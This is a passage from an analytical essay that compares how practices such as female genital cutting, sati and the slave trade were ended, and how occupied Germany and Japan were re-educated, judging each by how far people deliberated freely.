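Tostan, an organisation in Senegal supported by UNICEF and the Senegalese government, taught village women reading, health, problem-solving and project management. Mackie's *Female Genital Cutting* describes the case of Malicounda, a village of about 3,000 people. When the facilitator, whose ethnic group doesn't practise genital cutting, raised the subject, the women refused to take part and began speaking their own language. After several days they started comparing experiences and realised that many of them had suffered complications they had never mentioned to one another. They chose ending the practice as their first village project. The imam told them that Islam didn't require it and that he hadn't had his own daughters cut. On 31 July 1997, the village publicly gave up cutting.

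Mackie calls the teaching nondirective because nobody told the women what to do. A facilitator who returns to a subject over several days isn't entirely neutral, but the women could have chosen a different project or none.

People in another village, Keur Simbara, said they couldn't end the practice without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. Two men, one of them a 66-year-old imam who had taken the classes, spent eight weeks walking between these villages. In February 1998, fifty representatives of thirteen villages with 8,000 people declared that they would end it. Each of the ten villages had sent its chief and two women, but none had yet had Tostan's classes. Most of the 8,000 people therefore had much less chance to think the matter over than the women of Malicounda had.

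A declaration also puts pressure on families who disagree with it. People in Malicounda said they would find and punish anyone who continued cutting. This counts against the process, though the old custom had put just as much pressure on families who wanted to stop. Mackie relied partly on Tostan's own documents and on two weeks of interviews, so his account is better evidence of how the villages decided than of how many girls escaped cutting.

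### Neighbours who disagree

If cutting were a simple convention, nearly every family in a community would do it or nearly none would. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may lie about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna, which families there put on a girl's feet when she is cut. Traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The researchers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls who were starting school, and doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term.

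Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other communities' rates were spread out below that, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that didn't. Families who cut their daughters lived next door to families who did not. A test of 2,260 adults' attitudes found no sign of two opposed groups, so separate marriage markets within a community probably don't explain this mix.

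This is strong evidence against the idea that whole communities are trapped in a custom nobody wants. Marriage may still matter, since every community had some families who said they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. The economist interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* suggests that households have different thresholds. One might stop when half its neighbours have stopped, and another only when 70% have. A community could then remain mixed even though families watch what others do.

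Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, said in a University of Zurich announcement that a public declaration may gather only the families already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. But the study didn't test any declarations, and Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that it could not show which kind of campaign works best.

The same team then tried to use these local disagreements. For *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) made four versions of a 90-minute film about love and intrigue in a large Sudanese family. In three versions, the relatives also spend about 27 minutes arguing over whether to cut their daughters. They argue about health, religion and morals in one version, marriage prospects in another, and both in the third. The fourth version leaves out the subject of cutting.

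In the first experiment, 189 people watched a randomly chosen version of the film and then took a test of how readily they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Of those who saw the version without the argument, 35.6% associated uncut girls more with the positive words, compared with 67% to 73% for the other versions. The second experiment measured the attitudes of 7,729 people in 122 communities about a week after the screening. By then only the combined film had a clear effect, of about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Most of the change was among people who were already less hostile to uncut girls. Neither experiment measured whether fewer girls were cut.

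The Swiss committee of UNICEF paid for most of the work, the authorities in every community approved it, and participants agreed to take part. The films give both sides' arguments and have no villains. But in all three versions about cutting, the family decides to stop and the grandfather approves, so the writers chose the result of the debate. That is hardly manipulation, since writers choose how most stories end and the health risks are real. Vogt and colleagues also suggest putting such messages into commercial television, partly to reach people who would avoid a documentary. Those viewers would be less likely to know that someone was trying to change their minds, so the programme should name whoever paid for the message.

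### The girls of Meru

In 1956 the Njuri Ncheke, a council of male elders in the Meru district of Kenya, unanimously banned the cutting of girls. Formally this was a local decision, but *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)* (Thomas, 1996) shows that the British district commissioner had proposed the ban a month earlier, as a way for the Meru to show their loyalty. Britain was then fighting the Mau Mau rebellion, and a former headman recalled that nobody could argue with the authorities. When people complained, the council told them the ban came from the government, while the commissioner said it came from the council.

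Cutting was women's business in Meru. It made a girl an adult and gave her mother authority among other women. The district council also discussed the ban. Martha Kanini, its only woman member, recalled that the commissioner told her not to speak because he wanted men to discuss it.

Girls defied the ban by buying razor blades, going into the bush and cutting one another. Some were eight or younger, though the usual age had been thirteen or fourteen. Older women sometimes cut them again because they thought the girls hadn't done it properly. In three years, the courts charged more than 2,400 people, a third of them the girls. Fines ranged from 50 to 400 shillings, when a shepherd might earn 50 a month, and guards burned some families' houses. Many of the people Thomas interviewed thought the ban had led to more cutting, because Christianity had already been turning people away from the practice.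 But girls also beat and mocked others until they joined in, so defying the ban wasn't always a free choice either.

Mackie uses Meru to illustrate what psychologists call reactance, the urge to defend a freedom when someone threatens it. He thinks a ban works best near the end of a change, when most people already support it.

### The Gambia's ban

The Gambia banned female genital cutting in 2015 under Yahya Jammeh, who had seized power in a coup and ruled as an autocrat. About three quarters of Gambian women had been cut. In March 2024, 42 members of an elected National Assembly voted to advance a bill to re-legalise it. In July, the Assembly rejected the bill by 34 votes to 19. Touray (2026), in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban*, credits the bill's defeat to months of organising by Gambian feminists.

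Opponents then asked the Supreme Court to strike the ban down. allAfrica reported that in July 2026 a parliamentary officer told the judges the bill had gone through every required step in 2015. That may answer the legal complaint, but it is weak evidence that legislators under Jammeh could have voted against the bill. The 2024 vote is a better defence, because an elected parliament considered repealing the ban and kept it. As of August 2026, cutting was still illegal and some communities still practised it, according to allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026).

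allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) recounts that a one-month-old girl bled to death after being cut in August 2025. The ban may have led families to cut babies in secret, as the Meru ban led to the cutting of younger girls. But it can't be the only reason girls are cut younger, because Mackie cites research from before 2000 that had already found Gambians cutting girls at younger ages and with less ceremony.

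Supporters of repeal argue that families should be free to choose. The Point's *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026) replies that most of those cut are children, who can't make an informed choice. This is a good reply to parents who appeal to freedom. It also shows that the girl's freedom is at stake as well as her parents' freedom to refuse a campaign's message, because she can't undo the cutting if she later disagrees with it.

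### Foreign campaigns in Uganda

In March 2009 the Family Life Network, a Ugandan organisation, held a seminar in Kampala about homosexuality with three American speakers. One of them, the pastor Scott Lively, blamed gay people for Nazism and said they recruited children. He also met Ugandan lawmakers. Seven months later, the MP David Bahati introduced a bill that would have punished some homosexual acts with death. Lively called the death penalty too harsh and said he had recommended therapy.

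The Americans' seminar probably helped turn existing Ugandan hostility to gay people into a campaign for a new law. Uganda already had a law against homosexual acts, inherited from British rule, and in a 2013 Pew survey 96% of Ugandans said that society should not accept homosexuality.

President Yoweri Museveni signed a version of Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill that included life imprisonment in February 2014. The World Bank postponed a $90 million loan for health services, and several European governments withheld or redirected aid. That August, Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled the law because too few MPs had been present for the vote. In 2023 parliament passed another law, which allows the death penalty in some cases and up to 20 years in prison for "promoting" homosexuality. The World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda but resumed it in 2025, while the law was still in force.

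People who call one of these foreign campaigns interference often welcome the other. Someone who wants to judge both by their process can ask the same questions about each campaign, and about Tostan.

| | Tostan in Malicounda | American speakers in Uganda | Suspended aid to Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did local people invite it?** | Participants approved the facilitator. | A Ugandan group invited the speakers. | Some activists wanted pressure, and others warned against it. |
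| **Were its funding and aims open?** | Its main backers were public. | The aims were open, but American religious groups' spending in Uganda is hard to trace. | Donors announced what they were doing and why. |
| **Was its information true?** | The health risks were real. | Important claims were false. | Donors relied on money more than on information. |
| **Could people refuse?** | The village could, but a family that disagreed with it had less freedom afterwards. | Listeners could, but gay people could not refuse the resulting law. | Parliament could, though others bore much of the cost. |
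| **Did people the norm harmed have a voice?** | Women who had been cut led the change. | The seminar promoted hostility to them, and the 2023 law punishes people who argue their side. | Donors could consult them but made the decision themselves. |

The speakers fail this test because they spread falsehoods and because the campaign they encouraged led to a law that threatens its critics with prison, not because they were foreign, religious or opposed to homosexuality. A preacher who told Ugandan adults that gay relationships were sinful, but made no false claims and let gay people answer, would be much like Mill's missionaries.

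People who disagree about homosexuality can still use the questions in the table, though the questions require some judgement about harm. A supporter of the law could object that the last question is biased, because it is based on the assumption that gay people are the ones harmed, while supporters often say that they are protecting children. But even someone who thinks that a prisoner deserves a life sentence can see that it harms him, so the people who could face that sentence should be heard before parliament creates it. Someone should also speak for children, with evidence.

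Suspending aid is harder to judge because it can be a threat or a refusal to take part. A donor that stops funding police who arrest gay people is refusing to take part in the arrests. Postponing a health loan until parliament changes the law is much closer to coercion, and it hurts patients more than it hurts the MPs who voted for the law. Travel bans on the law's sponsors would be easier to defend under Fung's test of whom a disruption burdens. Mill's condition is only partly helpful here because gay Ugandans asked for help but disagreed about what would help them. In 2011, when Britain threatened to cut aid to countries that persecuted gay people, African activists warned that the cuts would hurt gay people too and lead others to blame them for the lost aid.

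### Who speaks for the community

Requiring outsiders to have a local invitation can give control to the people who benefit from the norm. In Meru, the men's council spoke for everybody, and the only woman at the district council kept quiet. When The Gambia's parliament voted on female genital cutting in 2024, only five of its 58 members were women. If outsiders had to wait for such bodies to invite them, the people with the strongest complaint might never get help.

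Asking women instead doesn't settle the matter. Older women in Meru protested against the ban, partly because they would have lost authority over younger women if the ceremony ended. Women who defend cutting may also have an adaptive preference, but a campaigner who dismisses every defender for that reason will hear only from people who already agree. Outsiders can also create unrepresentative spokespeople by paying the activists who say what donors like to hear.

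Speaking out can also be risky. Gambian women who describe their own cutting in public have met intimidation and ridicule, according to The Point's *From the TRRC to the Supreme Court* (2026), so other women's silence can't count as consent to the custom. In October 2026 a Gambian organisation started regional groups led by survivors (The Point, *WILL launches Regional Survivor Network to strengthen fight against FGM*, 2026). These groups may make it easier for others to speak.

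An invitation from a few of the people harmed seems enough to justify offering classes, medical information or a safe place to talk, since others can stay away, but it doesn't justify fining their neighbours. Before supporting a penalty, outsiders should ask women privately what they think, including women who are glad they were cut. They can't ask a one-month-old baby, and they can wait until she is old enough to answer only if nobody cuts her in the meantime.

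## Abolitions imposed by empire: sati and the slave trade

In 1829 the British government in Bengal banned sati, the burning of Hindu widows with their husbands' bodies, and from 1807 to 1867 Britain used its power to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Widows facing the pyre and captives on slave ships could not wait for others to finish a debate, and hardly anyone now wants either practice back. But nobody in Bengal voted on the ban, and naval captains boarded slave ships without first trying to persuade the traders. If these changes were acceptable, a standard that demands free deliberation seems mistaken.

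### Lawful and unlawful burnings

The East India Company, which governed Bengal on Britain's behalf, at first tolerated sati. According to a University of Texas account, sati was illegal within Calcutta from 1798, and elsewhere officials began in 1812 to distinguish voluntary burnings, which they allowed, from involuntary ones. The police had to stop a burning if someone had drugged or forced the widow, or if she was pregnant or under sixteen.

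This was a kind of process test, since it depended almost entirely on the widow's consent. But consent was hard to verify. A constable could notice that a widow was drunk, but he couldn't know whether her in-laws had pressured her the night before. According to Hansard, William Wilberforce, who had led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, told the House of Commons in 1821 that very few burnings were voluntary and that the usual consent was reluctant and extorted.

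The inspections also gave the permitted burnings a kind of official approval. William Bentinck, the governor-general who later banned sati, reported in *Rationale for banning Sati 1829* that most people thought the government's interference had, for this reason, done more harm than good. The approval also made a ban harder to justify. *'Pious Flames'* (Major 2004) quotes a judge who said the government couldn't consistently "declare to be murder today, that which we yesterday declared to be justifiable".

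From 1815, officials compiled yearly reports of sati. *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century* (Yang, 1987) gives their counts for the Bengal Presidency as 839 burnings in 1818 and 575 in 1823. The National Archives' *Suttee* gives 654 for 1821, and Bentinck gives 463 for 1828. The police must have missed some. Yang estimates that about 250,000 Hindu women in the presidency became widows each year, so roughly one in 400 burned.

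Almost half the women in the reports were 50 or older, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a young bride. In 1818, 123 were at least 70. Many were poor. One woman, Lugnee, was 90 and had been a widow for 25 years when she burned herself. Yang thinks sati was sometimes a ritual suicide near the end of life, a way to escape certain misery, because people regarded widows as unlucky and poor families found them expensive to keep. Even if nobody physically forced such a woman onto the pyre, her family's treatment of her could still be the reason she went.

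### Bentinck's ban

Mitta recounts in *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation* that Lord Amherst, Bentinck's predecessor, wrote in 1827 that he would rather trust to the spread of knowledge than prohibit sati. Bentinck took this option seriously, writing that if education had caused the recent fall in burnings, it would be unwise to disturb such a slow but sure process. But he saw no change of opinion outside Calcutta's upper classes. He attributed the fall to healthier seasons and to officials who discouraged the practice, or to police underreporting cases.

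Bentinck's main worry about banning sati was mutiny. He had been governor of Madras in 1806, when Indian soldiers at Vellore rebelled over what they saw as an attack on their religion. He therefore consulted 49 army officers about how their troops would react to a ban. Twenty-four favoured an immediate public ban, twenty wanted to end sati by less direct means, and five opposed any interference.

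He also talked to Rammohan Roy, the Bengali reformer who led the Indian campaign against sati. Roy had published dialogues between a defender and an opponent of the practice, arguing that under Hindu scripture a quiet and austere life was better for a widow than sati. But he had doubts about a legal ban and thought the police could suppress sati quietly by making it more and more difficult. He feared that an open prohibition would convince Hindus that the British had respected their religion only while fighting for power and would next force Christianity on them.

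Something like Roy's method had already worked in the district of Jessore, where an acting magistrate used powers the law didn't give him. Burnings there fell from 30 in 1824 to none in 1827. Bentinck rejected this approach for the whole country because Parliament required the government to rule by law. He had the better argument, at least for someone who cares about process, because people can read a published law and petition against it but can't easily appeal against a policeman's hints.

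Under the regulation of 4 December 1829, anyone who helped burn a widow was guilty of culpable homicide, even if she was willing. Courts could sentence people to death for forcing or drugging her. A month later, orthodox Hindus in Calcutta petitioned Bentinck against the ban. In the petition, which World History Commons' *Sati* reproduces, they wrote that widows burned "of their own accord and pleasure" and called interference an "unjust and intolerant dictation in matters of conscience". They dismissed Hindu supporters of the ban as people who had abandoned their ancestors' faith and ate forbidden food with Europeans.

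When Bentinck refused to change the law, they appealed to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for the colonies. Roy had by then joined about 300 other Hindus in thanking Bentinck. He brought a counter-petition to England, and Lord Lansdowne presented it to the House of Lords in July 1831, according to Hansard. The Privy Council upheld the ban in 1832.

There was much more argument than the word "imposed" suggests. Indians wrote on both sides, and the losing side got a hearing. But the judges were British, and Bentinck was confident of success mainly because he thought nobody in Bengal could resist. The ban seems to have worked. Yang reports that in districts where there had been many more burnings, the number soon fell to one or two. He credits Indian reformers as well as the penalties, and he thinks sati had always had more admirers than participants.

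### Who spoke for the widows

The orthodox petitioners said widows wanted to burn, and Wilberforce denied it. Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the women were marginal to the debate, which men used to argue about Hindu tradition, missionary work and the powers of a colonial government. On her account, officials put more effort into finding out whether they could safely interfere in religion than into finding out what widows faced.

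In *Sati and the Civilising Mission*, Major (2012) thinks Mani is right about the politics but leaves out the ethics. Toleration was a principle for many officials as well as a way of preventing revolts. While they debated sati, Parliament was deciding whether to let Roman Catholics hold public office, and the same people had to ask how far religious freedom went. Major also argues that the debate probably wouldn't have lasted nearly three decades if officials hadn't been uneasy about letting women burn.

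This is a good defence of the officials' sincerity, but they could sincerely want to protect widows without consulting them. Consulting widows might not have changed the decision to ban sati, but it probably would have changed what else the government did. A widow saved from the pyre by the ban still needed food and a welcome in her in-laws' house, and Hindu widows could not legally remarry until 1856.

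### The death of Roop Kanwar

After the rebellion of 1857, the British weakened the law against sati. From 1862, a person who had helped with a burning could argue that the widow had consented, which made the crime abetment of suicide, according to the BBC's *Sati*. Occasional burnings continued after India became independent in 1947.

On 4 September 1987, in the Rajasthan village of Deorala, 18-year-old Roop Kanwar burned on the pyre of her husband of eight months. Admirers said she had chosen to die, but others accused her in-laws of drugging her. According to Major, at least 250,000 people came to the village in the following days to honour her as a goddess. *Policing Sati* (Saxena, 2023) describes how women's groups protested and how a committee for the defence of sati, made up mostly of men and including no Hindu widows, demanded that widows keep the right to burn.

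India's parliament then passed a national law that allowed a death sentence for helping with a sati. This weakens the objection that opposition to sati was merely a foreign prejudice, because the parliament was elected and Indian women had campaigned for the law. But the new law had faults that Bentinck's didn't. Saxena points out that it made the widow liable to punishment if she acted voluntarily. She also thinks it discouraged witnesses, since anyone who admitted watching might be charged with glorifying the death. Nobody was convicted of killing Roop Kanwar, although a court convicted four people over another widow's death in 2002.

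### Forcing conduct and forcing belief

Bentinck's regulation punished people for helping to burn a widow but left them free to believe the burning was holy. Major retells a well-known story about a British general who received a delegation defending sati as their custom. He told them that they could build their pyre, but that his carpenters would build a gallows beside it, because the British had a custom of hanging men who burned women. The general's threat was crude, but it applied to what they did and still allowed them to disagree with him.

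The difference matters for a process standard because a law that forbids only the act lets a priest keep teaching that sati is a duty and a reformer keep answering him, and more widows will be alive to join the discussion. The English campaigner John Poynder, whom Major quotes, found a similar argument in John Locke. Locke thought a government had to tolerate other people's worship but not the sacrifice of infants, because killing an infant is a crime at home and doesn't become lawful in a religious assembly.

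Forcing people to change their conduct can also affect their beliefs. Bentinck denied that he wanted to convert Hindus to Christianity, but he hoped that ending the burnings would lead them to "a purer morality" and to give up other customs. Children who never see a practice may come to find it strange without hearing any argument against it. This is a weaker objection to a law than it may seem, because the children of Bengal could still hear the case for sati, and in a village that burned widows they would have learned to admire it with about as little thought.

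The 1987 law comes closer to coercing belief. It allows up to seven years in prison for glorifying sati, which includes supporting or justifying it. Stopping a crowd from cheering a woman onto the pyre helps protect her, but imprisoning someone who calmly argues, years later, that widows should have this choice protects nobody in particular. It also removes one side of a debate that reformers are very likely to win.

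### Patrols and gunboats

Britain's own withdrawal from the slave trade was fairly close to a change made through deliberation. Abolitionists petitioned and published for twenty years, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano described what had happened to them. The 1807 Act then forbade British subjects to trade in slaves. Few Britons could vote for Parliament, and no captive could, but Parliament was at least restraining its own people. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805.

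Other countries kept trading slaves, so the Royal Navy began to patrol the African coast. It needed treaties to search foreign ships in peacetime, and slavers evaded searches by changing flags. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols captured about 1,600 ships, freed about 150,000 people, and took up over 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850. But Kaufmann and Pape put the trade at an average of 525,000 people a decade from 1811 to 1850, or 2.1 million people. The navy therefore freed at most one person for every fourteen that slavers shipped in those years.

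About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. The eight losses they list add up to 1.95%, and the total is 1.78% only without the 0.17% for reduced exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the lost business of supplying slave traders. Only 0.05% went on naval, diplomatic and legal costs. Most of the rest came from no longer selling slaves or working them, and includes the effect of higher sugar prices. The sacrifice was real, but a good part of it was the loss of gains that Britain had no right to.

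Brazil was the largest remaining market. It had outlawed the import of slaves in 1831, under British pressure, but barely enforced the law. In 1845 the British Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts judge the cases without Brazil's agreement. In 1850 British warships went into Brazilian harbours after slavers and exchanged fire with a fort. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it. Imports fell from more than 50,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

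Kaufmann and Pape attribute this result to British coercion. Brazilian politicians had other reasons to end the trade, such as fear of slave revolts and a yellow fever epidemic that many people blamed on slave ships. They had held these fears for some time, or could have acted on them without warships in the harbour, so the timing supports Kaufmann and Pape's explanation. But Britain could only sink ships, and the trade ended when Brazilian officials began to arrest the traders on shore.

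Britain was inconsistent in its opposition to slavery. In 1846, a year after the Aberdeen Act, Parliament voted to equalise the duties on sugar, which helped slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba compete in Britain. Kaufmann and Pape also find that most committed abolitionists wanted above all to cleanse England of sin and corruption, and that their programme looked more like cultural imperialism than respect for Africans as equals. These facts give the people Britain claimed to be helping grounds for complaint, but not the slave traders.

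### What happened to the people the navy freed

The navy took most of them to Sierra Leone, a British colony in West Africa, where nearly 100,000 landed. Under the 1807 Act, officials could, without their consent, enlist them in the armed forces or bind them to a master as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Britain later shipped tens of thousands to its Caribbean colonies, where many worked on plantations under labour contracts. The navy landed about 27,000 people on the island of St Helena, and some 8,000 of them died there. In Brazil, around 11,000 officially free Africans had to serve for fourteen years or longer, and many of their employers treated them as slaves.

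Some freed people did much better. Slave raiders captured Samuel Ajayi Crowther as a boy in 1821, and the British navy took him off a Portuguese ship the next year. He went to school in Sierra Leone and became the first African bishop in the Anglican Church. Others bought condemned slave ships and sailed home to what is now Nigeria.

Almost anyone in a slave ship's hold would have chosen Sierra Leone over a Brazilian plantation. That preference justifies only the rescue, not signing away fourteen years of the captives' labour once they were ashore. Officials could have asked each of them where they wanted to go, and offered work and land in the colony to the many who could not have gone home safely.

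### Antislavery as a reason for conquest

In 1851 the British navy bombarded Lagos, drove out its ruler, who had refused to give up the slave trade, and installed a rival who promised to end it. Ten years later Britain annexed the town. Kaufmann and Pape point out that Britain's earlier bases in West Africa had almost no value except for fighting slavers, so the campaign doesn't look like a plan for conquest from the start, though it became useful for conquest.

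*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how the treaties against the slave trade helped create the new idea that states could intervene militarily to enforce a humanitarian norm. Abolition became a guiding purpose of what Europeans called civilising action. In the 1880s Leopold II of Belgium won foreign support for his rule over the Congo partly by promising to fight Arab slave traders. His agents then took hostages and killed villagers to force people to collect rubber.

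Leopold's crimes show why the same people shouldn't decide that a practice must be ended by force, supply the force, and then take the territory, though they aren't an argument against boarding a slave ship in 1820. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws the more general lesson that liberals should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

### Whether persuasion would have come too late

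If burnings had continued at the 1828 rate, more than 4,600 widows would have died during a ten-year wait for education to end sati. Amherst may have been right that the practice would eventually have died out, and Bentinck may have underestimated how many families were ready to stop. In 1823 a magistrate named Rattray suggested that people would welcome a government order as an excuse for giving up the custom. If he was right, the ban helped these families in roughly the way that pledges against footbinding helped Chinese parents, and it replaced persuasion with force less than it appears to have done. Roy's arguments had already given such families religious grounds for stopping, and Bentinck's regulation let them tell neighbours who expected a burning that the law forbade it.

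The record on the slave trade is clearer because Britain tried persuasion for decades. Governments signed treaties, but traders changed flags to evade them, and Brazil ignored its own law against the trade for nineteen years. Slavers shipped two million people between 1811 and 1850, before persuasion could help any of them or the navy could help most of them.

The captives also fought the trade themselves, revolting on roughly one slave voyage in ten, which forced traders to pay for larger crews and more weapons. Mill wanted outsiders to wait for a request for help, and it is hard to imagine a clearer request than a revolt. Enslaved people in Haiti began to overthrow slavery in 1791, long before Parliament acted, and the later revolt in Jamaica showed British voters that the slaves rejected their owners' claims about them. Brazil kept slavery until 1888, but before then the lawyer Luís Gama,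 whose father had sold him as a child, used the neglected law of 1831 to win freedom for hundreds of people in court.

### Whether the old practice was already coercive

Someone who judges moral change by its process can answer that the slave traders had prevented a free decision, since their captives had agreed to nothing. A naval captain who boarded a slave ship was stopping coercion, so he didn't need the trader's consent, just as a passer-by doesn't need a kidnapper's consent to intervene. This seems right, and it also strengthens the case for the imaginary governor who sent soldiers to protect widows' homes, because the brothers who turned the widows out were using force too. But he could have stopped the brothers at the door without threatening a whole family's harvest.

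The answer covers sati less completely. It applies to widows whom relatives drugged or held down, and arguably to those who burned because they expected hunger and contempt. It is much less clear that it applies to Lugnee, who had lived as a widow for 25 years. If she truly wanted to die, the ban would have taken that choice away from her. The best argument for including her is that officials had tried for years to separate willing widows from unwilling ones and failed, and that an exception for the willing gives greedy relatives a reason to manufacture consent. This argument is strong, but it accepts taking a choice away from a few women for the sake of many others, so it relies on outcomes as well as process.

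Even for the slave trade, the answer depends on a moral judgement. The trader would have said that the captain was the one using force and was stealing lawful property. To reject this, one has to hold that no law or vote can make a person property, which is an outcome constraint. Without that constraint, a process criterion can't be used to tell which man was the robber.

Empires can also overextend the argument that force is justified to stop coercion, because nearly every custom puts pressure on somebody. The argument justifies only the force needed to stop a particular act of coercion. Under it, the navy could free the people on a slave ship off Lagos, but not apprentice them for fourteen years or annex the town.

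These cases therefore refute the view that a practice may be ended only after its practitioners have been persuaded, but not a process standard for how people change their minds. Crowds gathered at Deorala after more than a century of laws against sati, and those who still revered the practice needed an argument against it, which threats of punishment could not provide.

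## The re-education of occupied Germany and Japan

Bentinck banned the burning of widows but left Hindus free to believe that it was holy. The Allies who occupied Germany and Japan in 1945 wanted to change beliefs as well as conduct. Through what they called re-education, they hoped to rid both populations of militarism, racial hatred and obedience to dictators. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies, and politicians still cite them as proof that an army can give a country better values. The historian Winkler notes in *Forced democratization* that George W. Bush used the German example to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

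### What the occupiers did

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed a zone of Germany. They dismissed Nazi Party members from public jobs, interned suspected criminals, ran or licensed every newspaper and rewrote the school curriculum. In the American zone, soldiers made many people visit concentration camps or attend films about them. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) reports that people who were there recalled that the Americans couldn't make the Germans who attended watch.

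From 1946, the western Allies left most individual cases to tribunals of Germans from the new democratic parties. *Trying Perpetrators* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2024) counts 545 of these tribunals and about 3.66 million cases. Defendants had to prove their innocence. About 1.4 million cases ended in an amnesty or stopped for some other reason. The tribunals exonerated 1.2 million people and convicted 931,106, most of them as "fellow travellers", who typically paid a fine or lost rank at work. Some officials refused to cooperate. In the Bavarian district of Wolfratshausen, where a fifth of the inhabitants had belonged to the Nazi Party, the district head and his associate stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known". By 1948, more than 80% of the civil servants whom the American military government had dismissed were back at work.

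In Japan, the Americans ran the occupation almost alone, under General Douglas MacArthur, and gave their orders through the Japanese government. They purged about 200,000 people from public life, most of them military officers. Pupils blacked out militaristic passages in their schoolbooks until new books arrived. MacArthur's censors read newspapers, books and private letters. They banned criticism of the occupation, articles that overemphasized the food shortage, and any mention of the censorship itself.

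These measures need to be judged separately. The Allies didn't need any German's consent to end the Nazi government's power to murder, just as a naval captain didn't need a slave trader's consent to board his ship. Removing a judge who had sent people to their deaths for criticising Hitler protected future defendants. But stopping a Japanese newspaper from complaining about hunger protected only the occupiers, and it kept people from the free discussion they were supposed to be learning.

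### What Germans told pollsters

German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Antisemitism in the American Zone (December 1946)* describes a poll by the American military government of 3,006 people in its zone and 409 in West Berlin. The pollsters used eight questions to class 20% of respondents as having little bias, 19% as nationalists, 22% as racists, 21% as antisemites and 18% as intense antisemites. Even in the least biased group, only 51% called National Socialism a bad idea rather than a good idea badly carried out, compared with 27% of the intense antisemites.

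Opinion had not moved much by the early 1950s. *Democracy and Retribution* (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, 2020) cites a 1949 poll in which 36% of Germans called Nazism a bad idea. In December 1951, only 5% said they felt guilty towards Jews, and 21% thought Jews were partly responsible for what had happened to them. In 1952, a former general told SS veterans that the real war criminals were the Allies, and more than half of West Germans thought he was at least partly right. Surveys in the early 1950s classed about a third of the population as antisemites, and Voigtländer and Voth report similar proportions into the 1970s. The surveys used different questions, so they give only a rough trend, but re-education had clearly not persuaded most Germans by the time the occupation ended.

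The tribunals also became less popular among Germans over time. In the American zone, 34% were satisfied with denazification in December 1946 and 32% were dissatisfied, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Public Attitudes toward Denazification (1946–47)*. By 1949, support had fallen to 17%. Some critics thought the tribunals were too lenient, a view 14% of respondents held in the winter of 1946–47.

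Polls may have overstated how much people changed, because antisemitism had become a public taboo. *The Perils of Privacy and Passivity* argues that West Germans in postwar discussion groups expressed old antisemitic and antidemocratic feelings in ways that seemed more innocent.

Yet these same people voted for democratic parties and obeyed the governments they elected. In *The Democratization Paradox* (2026), Huneke draws on Allied polls, oral histories and government memoranda to explain how. He suggests that ordinary Germans at first treated democracy as a set of empty rituals, got into the habit of following them, and saw much meaning in them only much later. The paradox of his title is that making a country democratic is itself an undemocratic policy. If he is right, the occupation changed Germans' behavior long before it changed their values, and most of the change in values came after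 the occupiers handed over power.

### Whether fairer denazification worked better

The four occupiers ran denazification differently, so researchers have compared their zones to see which approach worked best. Voigtländer and Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed that Jews have too much influence in the world, exploit the history of the Third Reich, and are partly responsible for their own persecution.

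| Zone | How the occupiers approached denazification | Committed antisemites, 1996 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| **American** | Every adult filled in a questionnaire, and tribunals convicted more people of serious offences than elsewhere in the west. | 6.7% |
| **British** | Officials targeted relatively few people and concentrated on powerful Nazis. | 3.9% |
| **French** | The tribunals dealt with a large share of the population but mostly imposed mild penalties. | 7.6% |
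| **Soviet** | Officials removed senior Nazis thoroughly but encouraged ordinary party members to join the Communists. | 3.0% |

Voigtländer and Voth think Germans learned more from a process that seemed fair. The Americans punished many minor Nazis quickly and left the most important cases until last, when the will to punish anyone had faded. The British went after the leaders first, and the public mostly supported this approach. Antisemitism was weaker in the British zone than in the American zone, and the difference doesn't seem to come from older local attitudes. Adjusting for each town's votes for antisemitic parties and the Nazis between 1890 and 1933 shrinks the gap only from 2.8 percentage points to 2.5. People in the British zone also held less antisemitic views when the comparison included only towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the two zones.

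But the French zone doesn't fit Voigtländer and Voth's explanation. French officials rejected collective guilt and wanted to judge each case on its merits, and Capoccia and Pop-Eleches rate the procedures there as the fairest of the three western zones. Yet the zone had the highest share of committed antisemites. The surveys covered few cities there, so the figure may be due to chance, but in that case it can't support the explanation either.

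Capoccia and Pop-Eleches studied support for democracy instead, using surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957. They found that people were less likely to oppose one-party rule in German states where tribunals had convicted more people of serious offences, which could mean prison or a labour camp, and more likely to oppose it where tribunals had convicted more fellow travellers. They think people accept a punishment if it seems to match the offence. Most Germans saw the defendants as fellow Germans who had only followed orders, so a fine seemed about right and prison seemed excessive. This finding is about what the public would accept and doesn't show that the prisoners deserved less.

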